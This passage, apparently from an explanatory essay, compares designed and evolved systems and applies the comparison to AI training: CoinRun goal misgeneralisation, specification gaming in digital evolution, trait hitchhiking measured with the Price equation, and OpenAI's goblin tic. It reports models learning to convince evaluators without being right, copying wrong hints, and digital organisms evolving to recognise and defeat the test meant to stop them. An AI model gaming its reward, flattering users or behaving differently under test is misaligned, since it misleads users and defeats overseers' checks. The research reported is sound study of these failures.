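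The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that nobody had shown QWERTY to be inferior. Dvorak had been involved in the Navy's experiments and had a financial interest in his keyboard. The experimenters also measured the Dvorak typists' progress from their first day to their last, but compared the QWERTY typists' average over the first four days with their average over the last four, which hid some of the QWERTY group's improvement.

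A more careful government study in 1956 retrained ten QWERTY typists on the Dvorak layout. They needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When ten other typists then began extra practice on QWERTY, they improved faster than the Dvorak group. Other research that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed gave the Dvorak layout an advantage of a few per cent at most.

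Liebowitz and Margolis's disagreement with David was about more than keyboards. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their argument for general readers published in *Reason*, they complain that people use the QWERTY story as evidence against free markets. Whatever one thinks of markets, their criticism of the Navy experiments is strong, and it leaves little evidence that typists would gain much from switching layouts. But it does not change where QWERTY came from. A computer has no metal arms to jam, yet its keyboard still has the layout of an 1870s typewriter. As with the panda's thumb, there is better evidence about the keyboard's history than about how badly it works.

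### Linux and a bacterium

Designed things also have leftovers, so a useless part is not enough to distinguish them from evolved ones. *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2010) compared how the working parts fit together in the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the operating system Linux. It used a map of which genes regulate which others in the bacterium and a map of which functions call which others in Linux.

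Yan and colleagues divided each network into three levels. "Master regulators" control other parts, but nothing in the network controls them. "Middle managers" both control other parts and have something controlling them. "Workhorses" control nothing. The researchers also looked at modules, each consisting of a master regulator and everything below it. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2010), in *Linux Versus E. coli*, gives these figures:

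| | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Master regulators and middle managers | under 5% of genes | over 80% of functions |
| Modules that overlap with others | 5% | about 80% |
| Oldest parts | Mostly workhorses, which have changed little | Often higher-level functions, which programmers have heavily rewritten |

Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how each system developed. Programmers find it easier to call an existing function than to write another, so many functions in Linux rely on a few general-purpose ones. A fault in one of these can cause trouble in many places, but programmers can keep adjusting it. Nobody repairs a bacterium's genes this way, and a mutation in a gene that many processes need is likely to be disastrous. Selection therefore favours separate modules and keeps the most heavily connected genes from changing much.

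The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one bacterium and one operating system, and one gene switching on another is only loosely like one function calling another. Zimmer adds that the human genome may turn out to be more like Linux, since many human genes have a large number of switches.

Designed systems can also have separate modules. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) mapped which packages (separately installed pieces of software) needed others to work in 14 releases of Debian, a large collection of software built around Linux. Over time, packages relied on one another more, but the network also became more clearly divided into modules. In simulations, removing a random package and everything that depended on it disabled a smaller share of the network in later releases. Programmers had therefore made the system sturdier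 while reusing more of it. This doesn't contradict the earlier comparison, because packages are much larger units than functions, but it does mean that neat modules are weak evidence of natural selection.

### Removing parts from AI models

Another way to compare designed and evolved systems is to damage them and see what happens. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, does this for the architectures of AI models. An architecture is the arrangement of a neural network's components, which human engineers usually choose, unlike the weights that training sets. Researchers who publish a new architecture often report ablations, in which they remove or change one component and test the model again. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 publications and calculated the effect of each as

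(score after the change − original score) / size of the original score

Spiro compared these effects with the effects of mutations on the fitness of organisms. In 568 of the ablations, researchers had removed a component completely:

| | Harmful | Neutral | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an AI component | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Mutations in a virus (VSV) | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Mutations in yeast | 60% | 37% | 3% |
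| Mutations in fruit flies | 52% | 45% | 3% |

In both AI models and organisms, most changes do harm and a few have very large effects. Spiro concludes that this pattern depends on how good and bad designs are arranged among all the possible ones, not on whether the changes come from people or mutations. A larger share of changes are beneficial in AI, which Spiro attributes to engineers deliberately trying things that might help.

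That is an odd reading of an ablation, because researchers usually remove a component to show that the model performs worse without it, not to improve the model. If the model performs better without the component, the engineers had published a design with a part that made it worse. The 13 per cent would then measure harmful leftovers in deliberately designed systems.

The figure of 13 per cent for beneficial removals is unreliable. Spiro collected 140 of the ablations by hand, all of them removals, and none was beneficial. A language model extracted the rest from published papers, and about 17 per cent of the removals it found were beneficial. Spiro suggests that the hand-collected set missed cases where engineers replaced a component with a better one. But the 13 per cent covers only removals, so replacements cannot explain the difference between the two sets.

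A simpler possibility is that some of the signs are wrong. For some measures, such as error rates, a lower score is better. If removing a component raises a model's error rate from 10 to 12 per cent, Spiro's formula gives an effect of +0.2, which looks like an improvement. Spiro does not mention correcting for this.

The match with biology is also weaker than it sounds. Spiro had data on individual mutations for only two of the biological cases, and reconstructed the other distributions from published summaries. Each virus mutation changed a single letter of the genome, a much smaller change than removing a whole component. Spiro measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. After rescaling to remove differences in average and spread, AI and fruit flies are only 0.07 apart. But the hand-collected and machine-extracted AI data are 0.287 apart, so the collection method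 seems to affect the distribution a great deal.

Even a close match would not show that engineering works like natural selection. Spiro acknowledges that deliberately introducing small errors into software produces a similar pattern, and that removing random parts from a Boeing 737 might too. Any system with many interdependent parts may show this pattern, whatever its origin.

### Patterns that can separate design from descent

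Designers can do three things that natural selection cannot, and each can affect where useless parts turn up. First, they can prepare for the future. The code for next year's television sets was ready before anything could use it. Like the racing car's tail, a finished part with no past use is a sign of a designer, even if the plan later fails and the part is never used.

Designers can also start again. Romano and colleagues tracked 13 of the Java programs they studied across more than one version. In one program, 60 dead (unused) methods appeared in one version and were gone from the next. The giraffe's nerve cannot lose its detour so suddenly, because embryos would have to develop differently. A new version that does the same job with none of the old parts is strong evidence of a designer.

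Old parts are much weaker evidence against a designer, since people often choose not to start again. Anyone with an ordinary computer can switch the keyboard to the Dvorak layout in the settings, but few people do. In five of the 13 Java programs, the number of dead methods never changed.

The most informative difference between design and selection may be that designers can copy from unrelated products. Microsoft could copy a mistake from a rival's spreadsheet, but mammals cannot acquire the better lung of birds or the forward-facing retina of octopuses. Useless parts in animals should therefore follow the family tree, as Darwin's rudimentary organs do, whereas features of manufactured things often spread from one family to another. For example, Spiro lists 14 features of AI architectures that different groups invented three to five times, but accepts that some of these inventions may not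 have been independent, because researchers read one another's papers.

This test works less well for bacteria, which can pass genes to bacteria that aren't their offspring. A gene that appears in two distantly related bacteria is therefore not evidence that a designer put it there. Sergei Maslov, a biologist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, calls this gene exchange "a kind of file sharing" in *Researchers find surprising similarities between genetic and computer codes* (2013). Maslov and Tin Yau Pang compared how often particular components occur in bacterial genomes and in Linux installations, and found similar patterns.

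The test can also fail when a company makes each model by altering the last and never borrows from competitors, because its leftover parts will then follow a family tree too. An investigator would then do better to look for a part that came from outside the family or was ready before anyone had a use for it.

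## Systems found by search against a specification

Engineers can also make a thing without designing its parts, by writing a test and having a computer search for something that passes it. Developers make today's AI models this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

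A developer begins with an intention, such as making a helpful assistant, and turns it into a specification that a computer can apply. A search then looks for a system that does well on the specification. If the specification doesn't capture the intention, a system can do well without doing what the developer wanted. Even with a good specification, the search may find a system that does the right thing during training for a reason that fails elsewhere. The finished system will also have features the specification doesn't cover, because nobody can write down everything that matters.

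### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex made in 1996 using artificial evolution. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or some other timing component for this, but Thompson allowed neither.

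The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 rows of 10 cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them in a simple logical operation and pass on the result. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, determined the whole arrangement. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long, and many people thought the task impossible.

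The search began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

| *k*₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two nearly equal constants. The upright bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone could be the one that gave 5 volts. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents that the program chose by rank, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

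Thompson also had to revise the score. An earlier version, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed because it gave the search no small improvements to build on. When *k*₁ and *k*₂ were equal, a quirk of the measurement gave a few points to circuits that merely connected the input to the output. The search got stuck on these useless circuits, much as a population can get stuck on a local peak. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero.

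The best of the first 50 circuits gave 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task perfectly.

Thompson fixed the cells' outputs at constant values, one after another, to find out which cells the circuit needed, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of the others had a path to the output. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output. One of these cells had two other signals passing through it, but its own result went nowhere. Fixing that result still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

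Anyone working from the wiring diagram would have removed the unconnected cells as useless, the mistake that Paley and Darwin both warned against. These cells are also a good sign that a search produced the circuit. Human engineers keep a design manageable by dividing it into parts and limiting how the parts affect one another, so they would be very unlikely to plan on using stray effects between cells. The search selected circuits only by their overall behaviour and could use any physical effect that improved it.

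The score did not require the circuit to work at other temperatures or on other chips. The circuit worked across the roughly 10°C range of laboratory temperatures during the experiment, but it faltered at 23.5°C and at 43°C. When Thompson loaded it into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. None of this was a flaw by the standard of the score, but it would be for a manufacturer who wanted to sell thousands of copies. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, which would add the missing requirements to the specification.

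### Scores that miss the intention

Thompson noticed the useless circuits early and corrected the score. Other researchers discovered that their scores were flawed only when they looked at the results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects their stories. In one, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures made of connected blocks that could jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that scored well by standing still.

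Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well as before. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, and instead of jumping it toppled head first, which swung its foot high into the air. Both scores sound like reasonable measures of jumping, but they failed because Krcah wrote them without imagining some of the bodies that the search covered.

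The same thing happens when people do the scoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

### Success for the wrong reason

Sometimes the score is sound but the training situations are flawed. Lehman and colleagues also describe small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored what the object was. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. They solved the problem by putting the objects in random order, without changing the score.

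*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case of this kind in reinforcement learning, an agent trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers later moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

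Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts capably in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what the reward measured, and so gets little reward. The term does not cover an agent that fails because it cannot get past the first obstacle.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily a simple success rate could hide the problem. Its agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the path of a player running to the right. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

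Under Sober's test for "selection for", there was selection for getting the coin and only selection of running right, because the agent would still have been rewarded for getting the coin if the coin had been placed somewhere other than the right-hand end during training. Yet the agent learned to run right. A network can earn the full reward by relying on anything that always accompanies the coin, so the test identifies what the reward depended on but not what the network relies on.

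*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose the best ways to pursue the intended goal *U* are exactly the best ways to pursue another goal *V* in every training situation, but in some other situation everything that is best for *V* is very bad for *U*. An agent that pursues *V* as well as possible everywhere will also behave in the best possible way for *U* in training, so a method that requires only the best performance in training may produce this agent. The proof does not establish how likely that is, and a training method might strongly favour agents that pursue *U*.

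The problem in CoinRun was easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a developer has to know which two things to separate, in this case the coin and the end of the level, and such pairs are harder to identify in a language model's training data than in a game with one coin.

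### Which goal does training favour?

When two goals fit the training equally well, the learning method determines which one the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and the researchers call the choice a misgeneralisation only by assuming that the agent was meant to collect lines.

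Researchers have more recently tried to predict such choices from an agent's training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. They trained 96 of these agents a second time, on an object that could have a different colour or shape. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs.

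The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had not used to calculate them. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the gem, so the preference evidently depends on details of the set-up.

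Preferences from the first round also persisted through the second, even for features the second object lacked. If both objects were red, the second round strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned less about the new shape than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the rounds could therefore change what the agent ended up pursuing.

Brown and Young also built a simple model that tracks a few numbers per agent through training. It predicted the agents' choices well, even after kinds of training it had not been fitted to. So behaviour outside training is not arbitrary, at least for small networks in toy mazes. Large language models go through many more kinds of training, so the method may not work as well for them.

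### Where the specification is silent

Training can also leave a model unable to make distinctions that its users need. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out exactly when a model that predicts the next word gains by telling two situations apart. The lowest loss it can reach is

unavoidable loss + extra loss from treating different situations as the same

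The extra loss is zero if the model merges only situations that lead to the same predictions throughout training.

Suppose two situations are equally common, and in a certain context the next word is "yes" with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A model that cannot distinguish them does best by predicting 0.5. Its average loss in that context is then 0.693 instead of 0.325, an increase of 0.368. If only one training context in a thousand is of this kind, the average increase across all contexts is 0.00037. If none is, the loss does not increase, and training does not favor learning the difference.

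Dalla Riva adds that any pressure towards simpler models will remove the least valuable distinctions first. This resembles the drift barrier, except that the penalty on complexity, rather than chance, outweighs the slight advantage of keeping them. The proof concerns the lowest loss a model could reach, and real training may not reach it.

Silence can also leave a model with something extra, such as the habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI found in some of its models.

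### Is training like evolution?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think evolution is a good guide to what training will produce. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, partly because developers grow AI rather than craft it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025).

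*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts without needing to understand winter. An instinct to hoard was much easier for selection to find than a brain that could plan for reproduction. Humans evolved a taste for sugar, not for nutrition, and now eat too much of it. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored visible leaks that people had made silent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce similar shortcuts. For example, the training data may not distinguish helping users from getting them to say the AI helped. They think this is why current models tend to flatter people.

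In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope objects to comparing AI training with human evolution. Natural selection shapes what adults want only indirectly, through genes that build a brain, which then learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes over a billion updates in 20 years, and death erases nearly all of them. AI training directly adjusts the network that developers will use. Pope also argues that a modern human and an ancient one are more like two separate training runs than one agent trained in one environment and moved to another, because modern humans do their learning in the modern world. Pope concludes that the gap between human wants and reproductive success is no evidence about AI.

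This is a strong objection to using human values as a forecast. It is weaker against the beaver example if the beaver's response to running water is largely innate, because selection then shaped the behaviour directly in one setting and the behaviour failed in another. The objection does not affect CoinRun, where the same network was trained in one setting and then moved to another.

In an essay first written in 2022 on the website TurnTrout, Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a model trained by reward need not seek reward. If somebody presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. It strengthens plans to seize the button only if the robot was already acting on them. Some people reply that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce reward-seekers.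 Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success and did not produce animals that seek it above all else.

Turner therefore uses evolution to argue that the target of a search need not become the goal of what it finds. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this too, but they and Turner disagree about how bad the result will be. A 2025 note concedes a limit to Turner's argument. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

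### How the two processes differ

Natural selection changes the mix of variants in a population, while gradient descent usually alters one network repeatedly. Thompson's search was closer to natural selection because it kept a population of circuits. This helped when he moved the circuit, because another member of the final population already worked almost perfectly in the new place. Training a single network leaves no such alternatives. In reinforcement learning, a model's sampled outputs compete with one another, but they all come from the same network.

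Gradient descent also uses far better information than evolution does about what to change. A giraffe's nerve could become shorter only if a suitable mutation occurred, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction of change for every weight at once. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under certain assumptions, evolution on average also follows the gradient of fitness, but much less efficiently. Both processes can get stuck on local peaks, but flaws that persist because the right change never occurred should be rarer in trained networks.

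Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference and find it worrying. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they suggest that genes for real friendliness were a compact way to make people seem friendly, because the human genome, at only about 750 megabytes, had no room for a complete guide to deception. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate patterns, so it has less need for compact solutions. Their account of human evolution is a guess, but it shows that more precise training need not produce better motives.

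Chance affects training through the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the sampling of outputs. It may determine which of several equally good solutions a network reaches. It does not explain the behaviour seen in CoinRun, since Langosco and colleagues repeated their experiments from different random starts and got the same result. The formula for genetic drift depends on population size, so it has no direct counterpart for a single network.

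Unused parts are usually less of a burden to a network than to an animal. A cavefish must use energy on its eyes, but a network's developers fix the number of weights in advance, and a weight that does nothing adds nothing to the loss. Thompson's score likewise did not reward using fewer cells. Developers can change this in a network by adding weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Without such pressure, useless structure is less likely to disappear from a network than from a cavefish.

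The largest difference may be that developers can intervene. They choose the training situations, look at the results, change the reward and train again. Belyaev intervened in a similar way with his foxes, but nobody does so for wild animals, so breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Intervention can still fail. Krcah's second score had a loophole, as the first did, and Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences after training on a new goal.

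A test can even select for behaviour that defeats it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, some organisms copied fast only part of the time, so enough of them still passed the test. He succeeded only by tracking copying rates down each family line and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

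Some conclusions about flaws do not depend on these differences. A search that selects systems by their results can find one that gets the right results for the wrong reason, whether the search changes genes or weights. It also puts no direct pressure on features that never affect the score. Experiments on trained networks establish both points without relying on evidence from biology. Evolution is a much poorer guide to how common such flaws will be in AI models, how harmful they will be or how long they will last, because those depend on the training data, the learning method and how well developers check the results.

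## How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded on purpose

Reinforcement learning can spread traits that merely tend to accompany good answers. In a popular method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose four of eight answers are correct, so each correct answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The word "therefore" happens to appear in three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. The answers with the word total +2, and those without it total −2. The update will tend to make "therefore" more common, even though the reward depended only on correctness.

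Adil Soubki, Elizabeth Tan and Miles Cranmer of the University of Cambridge call this trait hitchhiking. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, they measure it with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes.

### The Price equation

The first step is to give every output a trait score *s*. The score might be 1 if an answer is flattering and 0 if it is not. The trait's level *T* is the average score over everything the model might write, with each output weighted by its probability. A training update multiplies each output's probability by some factor:

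*ω* = new probability / old probability

The average of *ω*, weighted by the old probabilities, is 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1. (This assumes that the update does not make a previously impossible output possible.)

An output's score may itself change during the update, from *s* to *s* + Δ*s*. The trait's new level is then the average of *ω*(*s* + Δ*s*). If E stands for an average weighted by the old probabilities, the change in level is

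Δ*T* = E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

The covariance of *ω* and *s* measures how far they rise and fall together, and its definition is E[*ωs*] − E[*ω*]E[*s*]. Since E[*ω*] is 1, this is the same as the first two terms above, so

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when outputs with high trait scores gain probability. The other term, E[*ω*Δ*s*], is the transmission term, which covers changes in the scores themselves. In biology, these changes are differences between offspring and their parents. The transmission term is zero for traits of the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits inside the network, because an updated network may process the same text differently. If an update left every probability unchanged but raised some internal score by 0.1 on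 every output, the average score would rise by 0.1 without any selection.

As an example, suppose that 20 per cent of a model's outputs have a certain trait and that an update multiplies their probability by 1.2:

| | Share before | *ω* | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the trait | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Outputs without it | 80% | 0.95 | 76% |

If outputs with the trait score 1 and the rest score 0, the average of *ωs* is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and the average of *s* is 0.20. The covariance is therefore 0.04, which equals the rise from 20 to 24 per cent.

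Such small changes add up. The update in the example multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.2 / 0.95, or about 1.26. Ten such updates would take the trait from 20 per cent of outputs to about 72 per cent. If it had started at 0.1 per cent, they would take it only to about 1 per cent, which few people would notice. A trait that no output has cannot spread, because there is nothing for training to make more probable.

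Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation in a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each, few enough to calculate everything exactly. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. The researchers also gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when it started out more common among good answers, and declined when it started out more common among bad ones.

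A trait can covary with reward whether or not it helped to earn it. In Sober's toy, blackness and smallness covary equally with reaching the bottom, because the smallest balls are the black ones. The equation therefore measures selection of a trait, and researchers need a separate test to determine whether there was selection for it.

Soubki and colleagues' example from nature shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long. The researchers treat the long tail as a sign of fitness that does not itself increase a male's number of descendants. But they cite a 1982 experiment in which the biologist Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails with extra feathers, and those males were more successful at mating. If more mating leads to more offspring, there was selection for the long tail itself.

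### Copying wrong hints

To test the equation on a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. One question asks for (36 + 22) × 6 and offers four answers. The prompt also contains a hint, such as "My guess is B". The model received a reward of 1 for the correct letter and 0 for anything else, regardless of the hint.

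The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, from 10 to 90 per cent, and also trained some models without hints. They trained three models for each condition, each for 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, with eight answers to each.

To measure how much hints influenced the models, the researchers asked 512 further questions, each separately with two different wrong hints. The score was how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint recommended it than when the hint recommended another wrong answer. For example, a model that chose the wrong answer B 90 per cent of the time after hint B, but 5 per cent of the time after hint C, would score 0.85. A model that ignored hints would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1.

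Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models trained without hints or with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time. In every condition, the Price equation's estimate of the final change, averaged over the three models, was within 0.033 of the measured change.

Agreeing with the user was a good way for the models to earn the reward, although nobody rewarded agreement itself. With four options, a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so following a hint that is right half the time gives the correct answer twice as often as guessing. The prompt asked for a single letter, and the model could write no more than 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it had little room to work through the sum. If the hints were right 90 per cent of the time, a model that always copied them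 would get 90 per cent of the available reward without doing any arithmetic.

Copying the hints produced correct answers during training and stopped doing so when the hints were wrong. That makes it more like running right in CoinRun, a shortcut that earned reward, than like using the word "therefore", a habit that merely accompanied success. Soubki and colleagues still count copying as a hitchhiker because their definition includes both kinds of trait.

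The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove the trait. Making the hints less reliable would remove the advantage of copying them. Penalizing the word "therefore" would not reduce the number of correct answers, but penalizing copying would force the model to find another way to score, which might be arithmetic or another shortcut.

### Traits inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits in the internal activity of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which has about two billion weights. They trained it for 20 updates on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems, and again rewarded only correct answers. They found traits using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

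The tool provided 32,768 features, and the researchers chose 15 before training began. Five had the strongest positive correlation with correct answers, five had the strongest negative correlation, and five had almost none. The researchers did not need to know what any of the features meant. A feature's score for an answer was its highest activity anywhere in it.

Training would normally change these scores by changing how the network processes text. To prevent this, the researchers measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it. The transmission term was then exactly zero, so any change had to come from selection among outputs.

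Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The five unrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall. For each update, the changes predicted by the Price equation were about the right size and had a 0.98 correlation with the measured changes. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

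### Limits of the equation

The Price equation follows from the definitions of *ω* and of an average, so no experiment could have contradicted it, and the close match is not evidence for it. The experiments tested whether researchers can estimate its terms accurately from a sample of outputs. In the simulation, samples of 64 or more outputs per update kept the final error to about half a percentage point, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 2.4 points.

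Calculating *ω* also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the equation can account for a change that has happened but cannot forecast the next one. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast would need further assumptions about how the model and its traits will change. The features' correlations with correctness did give a rough idea of whether each feature would increase or decrease, but not by how much.

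Both language models were tiny by current standards, and their training was short and covered only arithmetic. Developers of large models are also unlikely to leave half the layers untrained just to make a trait easier to measure. If they train every layer, an internal feature that once indicated deception, for example, may come to indicate something else, so they will have to check it repeatedly.

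Soubki and colleagues suggest that developers who find an unwanted trait could subtract a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − *λ* × trait score

Here *λ* sets the size of the penalty. This can help only with traits that somebody has thought to measure.

A developer would also want to know what in the training is spreading a trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, introduces a framework for this question called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo's researchers developed it with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

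People who disagree about whether training will produce dishonest or power-seeking models mostly rely on verbal arguments, and Apollo Research hopes measurements will give them a common way to test those arguments. The team has tried the framework on several models and training set-ups. Its practical aim is to find and change the pressure behind a bad trait, instead of training against the trait after it appears. Finding that pressure goes further than measuring the Price covariance, which can be positive for many different reasons.

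### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unwanted trait through several generations of the models behind ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

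The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

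The instructions explained some of the whimsy. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a phrase more probable in one setting can make it more probable in others. OpenAI also describes how the habit can reinforce itself. Developers often train a model on its own earlier outputs, and once those outputs contain more goblins, the model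 learns to produce still more.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company discovered the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training examples contained many of both. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress such mentions.

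A faulty reward produced the goblins in Nerdy answers. OpenAI wanted playfulness, but the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The creatures themselves may not have raised the scores, since answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Sober's test would be to replace the goblin in an answer with something duller, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the score drops. OpenAI does not report doing this.

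The goblins in ordinary answers were a by-product, because the Nerdy reward never applied to those answers. In GPT-5.5 they were at least partly a leftover, because training examples from earlier models carried them over after the Nerdy personality was gone. OpenAI does not say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from those examples and how much from rewards still in use when its training began.

These causes need different remedies. Correcting the reward at the start would have prevented the problem, but it could not remove the goblins already in the training examples, so OpenAI also had to filter the examples. The instruction in Codex only hid the habit, and users can bring the goblins back by deleting that instruction.

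OpenAI's explanation fits the timing and the figures well, but most of the evidence is correlational. Training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would test it more directly.

### Misbehaviour that starts with gaming the reward

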